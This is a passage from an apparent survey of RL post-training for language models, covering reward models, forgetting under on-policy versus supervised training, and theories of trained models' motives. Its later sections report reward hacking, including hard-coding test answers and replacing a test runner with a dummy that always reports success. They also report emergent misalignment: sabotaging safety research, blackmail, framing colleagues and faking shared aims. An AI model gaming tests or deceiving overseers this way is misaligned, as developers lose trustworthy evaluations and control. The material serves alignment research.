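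Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Both versions used the same penalty for leaving the reference policy, so a difference in penalties could not account for the whole gap. The benefit also did not seem to come from having more generated examples, since nearly tripling the set of prompts barely changed the results. Reward models did predict unseen human comparisons better than policies trained on the same data, but this result itself needed explaining.

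They argue that checking is often easier than generating. In a maze, a few successful routes can be enough to teach a reward model the rule "reach the exit without crossing a wall", while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If training finds simple rules from fewer examples, the reward model can learn the rule accurately from too little data to teach the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all the policies the network can represent.

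Evidence from the summaries supports this. When the researchers used reward models to choose the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of the same size. A much larger one did no better. Judging these summaries therefore seems to require less capacity than writing them. The explanation also treats training largely as selection, because it covers which policies are candidates but not how training reaches one of them.

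The difference in difficulty between checking answers and generating them cannot explain every advantage of fresh data. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, the same reward model labelled both the fixed and the fresh pairs, so both kinds of training benefited from checking being easier. The fresh runs also obtained judgements of answers that the policy had only recently learned to give. In the mathematics runs, the checker correctly labelled every new answer, so the fresh samples did add information.

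One of Swamy and colleagues' tests also suggests that it matters which policy supplies the samples. They trained a reward model on comparisons that used only the starting policy's summaries. Labelling more summaries from the starting policy gave about the same result as offline DPO. When they instead sampled from the policy that offline DPO had produced, training improved that policy further.

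## On-policy data and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The source of the training data affects how much the model forgets. Several studies have found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning that reaches a similar score on the new task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving Countdown puzzles. They measured the average change across the two tasks not used in training, a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests. Supervised training used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GRPO used answers from the model being trained,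 each with a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives results for the larger models in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
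| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark also fell from 41.6 percent to zero after supervised training on Countdown. After GRPO, the win rate was 42.0 percent.

### Testing the possible causes

Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the GRPO runs, which might have been enough to keep the model near its starting point. Gains and losses stayed similar in every case except the Llama models trained on instructions.

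They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot little, but they usually learned less as well, and a model that barely changes is unlikely to forget much. The fairest comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where the gains were similar, at 11.9 points with REINFORCE and 10.4 with supervised training. Qwen's performance on other tasks fell by 29.2 points after supervised training but did not fall after REINFORCE.

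To test the remaining difference, the source of the data, the researchers kept the supervised loss and varied which model wrote the answers and when. Training on correct answers that the starting model had generated beforehand still caused severe forgetting. Qwen models that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training, with little or no forgetting. Supervised training on answers recorded during a GRPO run came close to GRPO itself. The data therefore did not have to come from the current model at every training step.

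*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning limits forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers or because it makes wrong answers less likely. On chemistry questions, training only on the current model's correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A preference method that made wrong answers less likely, but took all its examples from other models, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

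### A nearby solution among many

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the effect to how far each method moves the model from its starting policy. Most tasks have many perfect solutions, and training on the model's own samples tends to reach one near that policy.

Take again the model that answers 17 × 24 correctly a quarter of the time, and suppose it reaches 408 by rounding 17 three times as often as by splitting 24. Many policies always answer 408, but their KL divergences from the starting policy are very different:

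| Policy that always answers 408 | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|
| Rounds 75 percent of the time, splits 25 percent | 1.39 |
| Always rounds | 1.67 |
| Always splits | 2.77 |
| Always uses a method that the starting model used once in a million answers | 13.8 |

On-policy training samples mostly rounding and splitting, so those are the methods it can reinforce. Imitation trains the model toward whatever method the demonstrations use. If they all use the method the model would choose one time in a million, the loss is lowest for a policy that uses it too, even though the model already knew two good methods.

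Shenfeld and colleagues proved an idealised version of this, in which a program repeatedly keeps the correct samples from the current policy and fits the policy to them as closely as possible. Under certain conditions on the available policies, the result is the policy in the first row of the table, the perfect policy with the smallest divergence from the starting policy.

Neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, and one policy gradient step does much less than a full fit. With a separate logit for each method, the plain policy gradient also favours the more common method. When the policy in the example reaches 99 percent accuracy, it rounds in 96 percent of its answers and splits in 3 percent. This is not the nearest solution, but the policy still uses only methods it had at the start.

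To test the explanation, the researchers trained small networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct, so many labellings earned a perfect score. The networks had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that. Supervised training caused more forgetting than GRPO when it used an arbitrary correct labelling, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, but less when it used the correct labelling closest to the starting network's own predictions.

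Selection by score would not favour any of these labellings over the others. The network that training produced depended on who supplied the labels and on the starting network's predictions. Someone who knew only the scoring rule could predict that the final network would tell even digits from odd, but not how well it would still recognise a shoe.

### How well divergence predicts forgetting

In the digit experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. The figure was 71 percent in the main experiments, where they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use without a KL penalty. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 percent in the digit experiment. That weaker relationship fits the disputed evidence that evolution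 strategies can move weights a long way without much forgetting.

Other studies found a weaker relationship. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.52. In their MMLU experiments with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the model's own earlier answers moved it less far than training on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9).

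That result fits the theory poorly in another way. The starting model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest perfect policy, so training on them should have caused very little forgetting. But the model moved almost ten times as far as it did with GRPO, which suggests that supervised training overshot that policy. Repeated large steps on a few samples per prompt could cause this overshoot.

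*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied a single Qwen model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of its old skills than supervised training did, despite a larger divergence. But their reinforcement learning run continued from the supervised model, so the two methods were not compared cleanly.

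Even a strong correlation doesn't explain why a change on chemistry questions should damage programming. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe one possible mechanism, using a simple linear classifier. The same answer can be worded in several ways, such as "4" and "four", and even a teacher who is always right prefers some wordings to others. Supervised training raises the scores of the preferred wordings on inputs that resemble the new task. If the preference is stronger for one answer than for the other, a preferred wording of the wrong answer can end up scoring higher than every wording of the right one, even on an old task the model had mastered.

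A reward for correctness is the same for every wording of an answer. Liang and colleagues proved that if a model is equally likely to use any of these wordings, following the exact policy gradient keeps them equally likely. This isn't guaranteed with sampled gradients, because chance can make one of several equally good answers more likely than the others.

### Forward and reverse KL

A second explanation depends on the direction of the KL divergence between a target p and the policy π. Supervised training uses the demonstrations as the target and minimises the forward KL, D_KL(p ‖ π), which is large when the policy rarely produces something common in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, D_KL(π ‖ p), which is large when the policy often produces something rare in the target. A policy that cannot match both parts of a target tends to settle on one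 under the reverse KL and to spread over both under the forward KL, as in the example of English and Spanish greetings. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to forget more.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that expectation for a policy with a single bell-shaped peak. A peak at −3 represented the old knowledge, and a peak at 3.5 represented the new task. By the time the policy had learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with the forward KL and 0.70 with the reverse KL.

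The order reversed when the policy had two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5. Training with the reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Training with the forward KL, which used only samples from the new task, also took probability from the old peak, and the overlap fell by 0.12. If a policy has a second peak near the new task, that peak can move while the old one stays in place. When the second peak started much further away, the reverse KL caused forgetting as well.

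*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives the arithmetic for peaks that don't overlap. Let β be the share of the policy's probability in the old peak and α the share in the target, and suppose both peaks already have the right shape. Then:

forward KL, new data only: log(1 / (1 − β))

reverse KL, full target: β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

When α = 0.75, a policy with an initial β of 0.75 starts with a forward KL of 1.39, which falls to zero only when the old peak has vanished. Its reverse KL starts at zero and would rise to 1.39 if the old peak vanished.

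But the two formulas also have different targets. If the supervised data included the old peak in its proper share, the forward KL would also be lowest at β = 0.75. The old peak survives because the target contains it, whichever direction of KL is used. GRPO without a KL penalty has no such target and still caused little forgetting in most of the experiments, so the two-peak example can't fully explain the result. The example also puts old and new knowledge in a single distribution, whereas a language model's old abilities mostly concern other prompts.

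### Supervised training that forgets less

The most serious challenge to these findings is that the supervised runs may have used poor settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, then lowered the learning rate and batch size for supervised training. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the loss elsewhere.

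| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared without any on-policy data. GRPO kept a clear advantage in retention only for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned less, even with more passes through the data. However, smaller batches allow more updates per pass. The criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best results from many settings of each method.

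Joshi and colleagues also tested the method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). In this on-policy method, the model writes text without seeing a demonstration, and a copy of the model that has seen the demonstration grades that text. The method and well-tuned supervised training did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, the on-policy method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The on-policy method also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data may therefore make forgetting easier to avoid without being necessary.

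The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the type of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, such as a program, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Some of the apparent loss may be a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of knowledge.

Changing the supervised data or its weighting also reduces forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives less weight to demonstration tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) mixes in pretraining data, which allows a high learning rate without much forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest model answer a few old prompts and adds its successful answers to the new examples.

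### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can cause severe losses on some benchmarks even when the average score doesn't change. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models with two to eight billion parameters on one domain at a time. Gains on some benchmarks kept the overall average flat, but the score on the worst-affected benchmark fell by as much as 67 percent.

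During a long run, a model can also forget skills it learned earlier in the same run. GRPO provides no signal on a problem the model always solves, so updates for other problems can erode the skill without correction. The signal returns once the model fails occasionally, unless the skill has eroded so quickly that none of the sampled answers are correct.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated the effect of this changing stream of data. They recorded the better-than-average answers from GRPO runs and used them for supervised training on two copies of the starting model, one with the answers in their original order and the other with them in random order. In all six combinations of model and task, the copy trained in the original order ended further below its own earlier best.

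Two copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model learned to program with the same starting weights, examples and loss function, but one saw the examples in their original order and the other in random order. The average shortfall from each problem's best success rate was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 in random order, a difference due to the order alone. Final accuracy was 53.2 percent in the original order and 57.0 percent in random order. A live reinforcement learning run can't shuffle in answers the model hasn't generated yet, but it can replay old successes, which also reduced forgetting.

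## What the feedback loop means for predicting a trained model's motives

Two models can earn the same reward in training and still behave differently in new situations. To predict what a model will do there, people often ask what it wants. A motive here is a summary of behaviour, so a model wants something if it tends to choose the actions it expects to bring that thing about. On the selection view, training should favour models that want whatever the scoring rule rewards, so the rule seems to indicate the motive. But an on-policy update can reward only what the model has actually done, and researchers disagree about how much this weakens the inference.

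### Reward as reinforcement

The best-known argument against the inference is in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's example, a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and a person presses a button to reward it each time. Turner calls the robot a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such a robot would press the button itself if it could. Turner argues that training will not usually produce a reward optimiser.

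The argument starts with the policy gradient update, in which a positive reward makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations. This strengthens habits such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about rewards while it tidied, there are no such thoughts for the update to strengthen. Turner wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but later withdrew this as a general claim. A gradient step changes any parameter whose adjustment would make the action more likely, even one that played little part in producing it.

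Training does select for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching the only red object in the room, it does as well by seeking red objects as by seeking reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it did not produce people who care only about having descendants.

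Turner also considers theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy. Value iteration, for example, works backwards from each reward through all the states that could lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the algorithm would give a high value to every step towards it, so the agent would seek it out, but a learner that has never tried the drug has no reason to go. Such guarantees require the learner to keep trying every action, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world.

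### Selection among cognitive patterns

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, keep the idea of selection but apply it to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will gain influence, they graph an action's consequences. For a coding agent, actions affect how many tests a program passes and how a reward model scores it. These determine the reward, which determines how much influence the pattern has in the finished model.

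Quite different motives can do equally well on this graph. The model might seek reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It might have a long-term goal that it could pursue better after deployment, which gives it a reason to score well now. Or it might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, that together earn the maximum reward. If the reward is flawed, the behaviour the developers intended does slightly worse than all of these, because it doesn't involve reward hacking, which is earning reward in unintended ways, such as ending a program before its tests can fail.

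To choose among the possibilities, Mallen and Shlegeris add a prior, an estimate of how likely each pattern is for reasons other than its reward. Pretraining makes some patterns common from the start, and networks may favour patterns that are simple or quick to compute. The number of possible goals might matter too, since many different long-term goals would give a model the same reason to score well. A commenter objected that counting goals is uninformative without knowing how likely a network is to learn each one.

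The replicator equation, which describes selection among behaviours inside one policy, shows how reward and prior combine. Suppose a model contains three dispositions and exact replicator updates act on them. In the table, the step sizes add up to 10 for short training and 50 for long training.

| Disposition | Starting share | Reward | Share after short training | Share after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
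| Does the task as intended | 0.900 | 0.8 | 0.549 | 0.0004 |
| Uses the test hacks it knows | 0.099 | 1 | 0.446 | 0.990 |
| Seeks reward | 0.001 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

After short training, the intended disposition is still the most common, even though it earns the least reward. Long training almost eliminates it, but the other two dispositions keep their original ratio of 99 to 1 because they earn the same reward. Someone who knew the reward could therefore predict that the model will hack, but not why.

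The table assumes the policy tries the hacks. If it never does, all three dispositions earn 0.8, and their shares stay the same however long training lasts. Mallen and Shlegeris accept this point, and think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning hacks that would have earned more reward, because these "were never explored during training". They think these models therefore stay closer to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

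Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a case that their graph handles badly. A model tries a clumsy hack early in training, is penalised, and never tries anything similar again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. A graph of one typical episode cannot predict this, because each update depends on how earlier updates changed the model. They find such path dependence somewhat plausible and concede that it would make their model much less useful. More generally, a model's choices during training can affect which of its dispositions training changes.

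The table's fixed rewards are also unrealistic. Developers test their models, close loopholes and train again, so a disposition that earned the most reward last month may earn less now. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared several ways to reduce reward hacking in a four-billion-parameter model, including penalties for hacks that a detector had caught. With the best methods, the model performed about as well as one trained without loopholes. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that repeated testing also favours models that merely look good on the tests.

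In 2026, Mallen added that the selection model leaves out reflection. A capable AI model might reconsider its own aims, and Mallen thinks this could be the main cause of its motives. Motives may also change after deployment if copies of a model share memories or influence one another. Neither process needs a reward, so even a perfect account of training would not cover them.

### Replies that predict reward-seeking

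Critics of Turner's essay argue that seeking reward scores higher than trying to do the task whenever the two call for different behavior, and that this happens throughout ordinary training. Human raters, for example, may prefer answers that sound confident, so a model trained on their ratings can often do slightly better by predicting their reactions than by trying only to be right. The policy therefore does not need to find a rare exploit by chance.

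This largely answers the point about exploration, but it requires a lot of training and a reward that stays the same for long enough. In the idealised model behind the table, a disposition that earns 0.01 more reward than another improves its odds by a factor of only 1.1 when the step sizes add up to 10, and by a factor of 148 when they add up to 500.

The convergence theorems for the policy gradient are of limited use for predicting a model's motives. Under their idealised conditions, which include unchanging rewards and unlimited time, a model will eventually hack wherever hacking earns the most reward. But a robot that seeks red objects and one that seeks reward could both follow the optimal policy in a room where the goal is the only red object. Training can distinguish the two only if it includes rooms with other red objects.

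Broad training can provide such cases. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a patchwork of drives does badly on a new kind of task that none of its drives suit, while a general reward-seeker can work out what the task rewards. Suppose the model moves, after the long training in the table, to tasks whose loopholes only the reward-seeking disposition can find. That disposition earns 1 and the others earn 0.8. After the same amount of training again, its share rises from 1 percent to more than 99 percent. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, however, a few narrow drives may be enough to earn the maximum on every task.

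Others reply that Turner's claim covers only a narrow class of algorithms. A note added to the essay in 2023 limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world. These include the usual methods for training language models, so the claim can still be relevant despite this limit. But a model-free method can produce a policy that does its own planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (Gwern, 2024) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine.

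A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left arm because that arm gives more reward. If the arms swap, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. A recurrent network, which has memory, can receive its past rewards as input. Once trained through many swaps, it switches arms after a few failures, even with its parameters frozen. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the worse one 20 percent, and the chance that they have just swapped is one in 1,000. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, so after five failures in a row a swap is slightly more likely than not.

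Gwern concludes that a training algorithm with no concept of the environment can still produce a policy that pursues reward. In the example, the policy must receive rewards as inputs, and there must be enough swaps to make tracking them worthwhile. The example doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, though, because getting the reward is the whole task, and the network never has to choose between the reward and the task.

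A model that understands its situation can also find a rewarded action by reasoning rather than by chance. A language model that has read about faulty tests may recognise one and exploit it on the first attempt. This weakens the comparison with the untried drug. Someone who has never taken the drug can still know what it would do, though that knowledge may be a reason to avoid it.

### Hacking without seeking reward

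By 2025, language models were often hacking their rewards, and many people took this as evidence against Turner. That December, Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two things. The first is finding an unintended way to pass tests, as when a model writes the expected results into its program. The second is seeking reward for its own sake, and a model that did this would also try to change the reward signal directly if that would bring more reward. Turner's earlier essay was about the second kind, and Turner thinks almost all the hacking seen so far is of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a Claude model almost never altered its own reward function, even after training meant to lead it step by step to do so.

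The distinction is reasonable but makes the claim hard to test, because both kinds of model hack in the same way during most training tasks. Even when a model writes about getting a high reward, the phrase may only refer to doing well. Turner therefore proposed a test. Across varied tasks, the model would have to prefer reward without task completion more than 70 percent of the time and try to influence the reward signal. It would also have to acquire this tendency from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encouraged it. Turner predicts that this will not happen.

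Turner has nevertheless become less confident in the original argument than in 2022. It assumed that a learner would form other habits long before it learned what reward was. Language models have already learned the concept before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and be reinforced. Their training data also includes many stories about AI systems that pursue reward, and they may imitate those systems.

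### Whether a model meets the exploit

Several experiments have tested how much a model's first encounter with a hack matters. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on hard programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings.

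In other runs, the prompt gave no hints, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. All four learned to hack when they had both the documents and the hints. Exploiting the loopholes brought the same reward in every case, so no one could have predicted these results from the reward alone.

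Training on the documents taught the models about the loopholes but gave them very little tendency to exploit them. Before reinforcement learning, these models rarely hacked when the prompt didn't describe the loopholes, and the original models never did. To make hacking common, Golechha and colleagues had to sample larger groups of answers and loosen the clipping limit. The results fit the earlier evidence that training can build on a few successes.

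A model's failure to find one set of exploits doesn't mean it will miss others. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks, with no descriptions of the hacks and a curriculum that encouraged exploration. Both models discovered hacks fairly easily. On one set of tasks with varied tests, the researchers had tried to rule out any hack that would always work, but the models found one by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

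Encouraging a model to explore may affect only how soon it finds an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that, on a simple task with a high-reward shortcut, a model told to explore took longer to settle on the shortcut but still did so once it had found it. A large bonus for randomness made training unstable and the model's output incoherent.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found that the starting model matters. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, though a few exploits appeared only after fine-tuning. When researchers no longer asked for hacks, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of problems, while Qwen exploited less than 5 percent. Qwen had also been slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI suspects the two results are connected.

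### What hacking teaches a model

Training that reinforces the same hack can produce quite different models. An Anthropic study from November 2025 drew attention to this. As Golechha and colleagues describe it, the researchers used coding environments from Anthropic's production training and told models about the loopholes through either prompts or synthetic documents. Once the models had learned to hack, they also behaved badly on unrelated tests, sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broader misbehavior "emergent misalignment".

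According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the hacks without such help. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model hacks, but not how often a model would discover the hacks in an ordinary run.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs failed, and described the hacks in the prompt. Over 24 updates of GRPO, hacking rose to nearly 100 percent in the runs that learned it. Misalignment rose at about the same time on evaluations that included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Misalignment did not rise this way in runs that never learned to hack.

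Other attempts found less misalignment. In Golechha and colleagues' runs with hints, the highest-scoring models averaged only about 4 to 6 percent on a combined measure of misalignment. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the documents did worse, but its results differed between seeds, with one run framing the colleague 65 percent of the time and another 39 percent. Hacking may not explain all of this, because the model also became slightly more misaligned when it trained without loopholes.

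Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no broad misalignment, even though their models hacked often. Scores were near zero on six tests from Anthropic's study, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Supervised training on bad examples can make both models broadly misaligned, so they are not immune. The researchers suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. They also say that learning many different hacks might make a model less likely to form a general identity as a hacker. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

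Their results also bear on whether hacking creates a general desire for reward. Training increased the models' hacking on unfamiliar tasks, including one where they could cheat at chess, but the increase was uneven. In a maze task, the models rarely looked for a file on the computer that contained the reward function, although they exploited it the few times they found it. In a number-guessing task, they chose the highest-reward action once they had found it, but they seldom explored enough to find it.

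A general reward-seeker should have looked harder for ways to get reward. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of hacks and a mild preference for using them, which is closer to Mallen and Shlegeris's patchwork than to reward-seeking. They caution that almost all the training tasks involved software, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent drive.

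### Inoculation prompting

If what a model learns from hacking depends on how it understands the behaviour, changing the instructions might change what it learns. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving out the request afterwards. The first experiments used fixed data, so there was no feedback loop and the behaviour in the data stayed the same when the instructions changed.

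In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. They added an instruction to each problem asking for code that would work only on that test. When evaluated without the instruction, the model hacked the test less often and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than it had before training.

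In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. With no special prompt, the model later answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in French. A prompt describing the assistant as malicious also greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but the model still learned to write such code.

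Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The earlier formula for supervised training gives a rough estimate of the effect. If one parameter controls a trait with probability p, each example moves that parameter at a rate of 1 − p, so a prompt that raises p from 5 to 95 percent reduces the rate from 0.95 to 0.05. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better in three of Wichers and colleagues' four settings, and with a second model in the fourth (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90).

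In on-policy training, an inoculation prompt also changes which behaviour the model samples. The policy gradient moves the parameter at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the hack. If the prompt raises p from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, this rate increases about 250 times. Inoculation can therefore make a model learn to hack sooner, even if it learns a less harmful general lesson. Wichers and colleagues propose separating the two effects by sampling answers with the ordinary prompt, then training on them as if the prompt had asked for the hack.

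Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. Anthropic found it effective, and so did Jose and Stastny. Their prompt presented hacking as acceptable in the current task, and the resulting models hacked but were otherwise about as well behaved as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues tested six prompts on a smaller model, with one run for each. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when it was asked to, and inoculation gave no clear benefit. The runs used a KL penalty, which may have affected the results.

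Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke of hacking more favourably, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

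After training on documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to hack adopted those views, as planned. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create a new association more easily than it can override an old one. This is discouraging for anyone trying to estimate the prior in Mallen and Shlegeris's model, because a language model's statements about hacking did not predict how hacking would change it.

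Inoculation may also hide a disposition without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious assistant, then tested it with other prompts. The model still gave misaligned answers under several, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues likewise found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could bring back the broad misalignment, even though that prompt never appeared in training.
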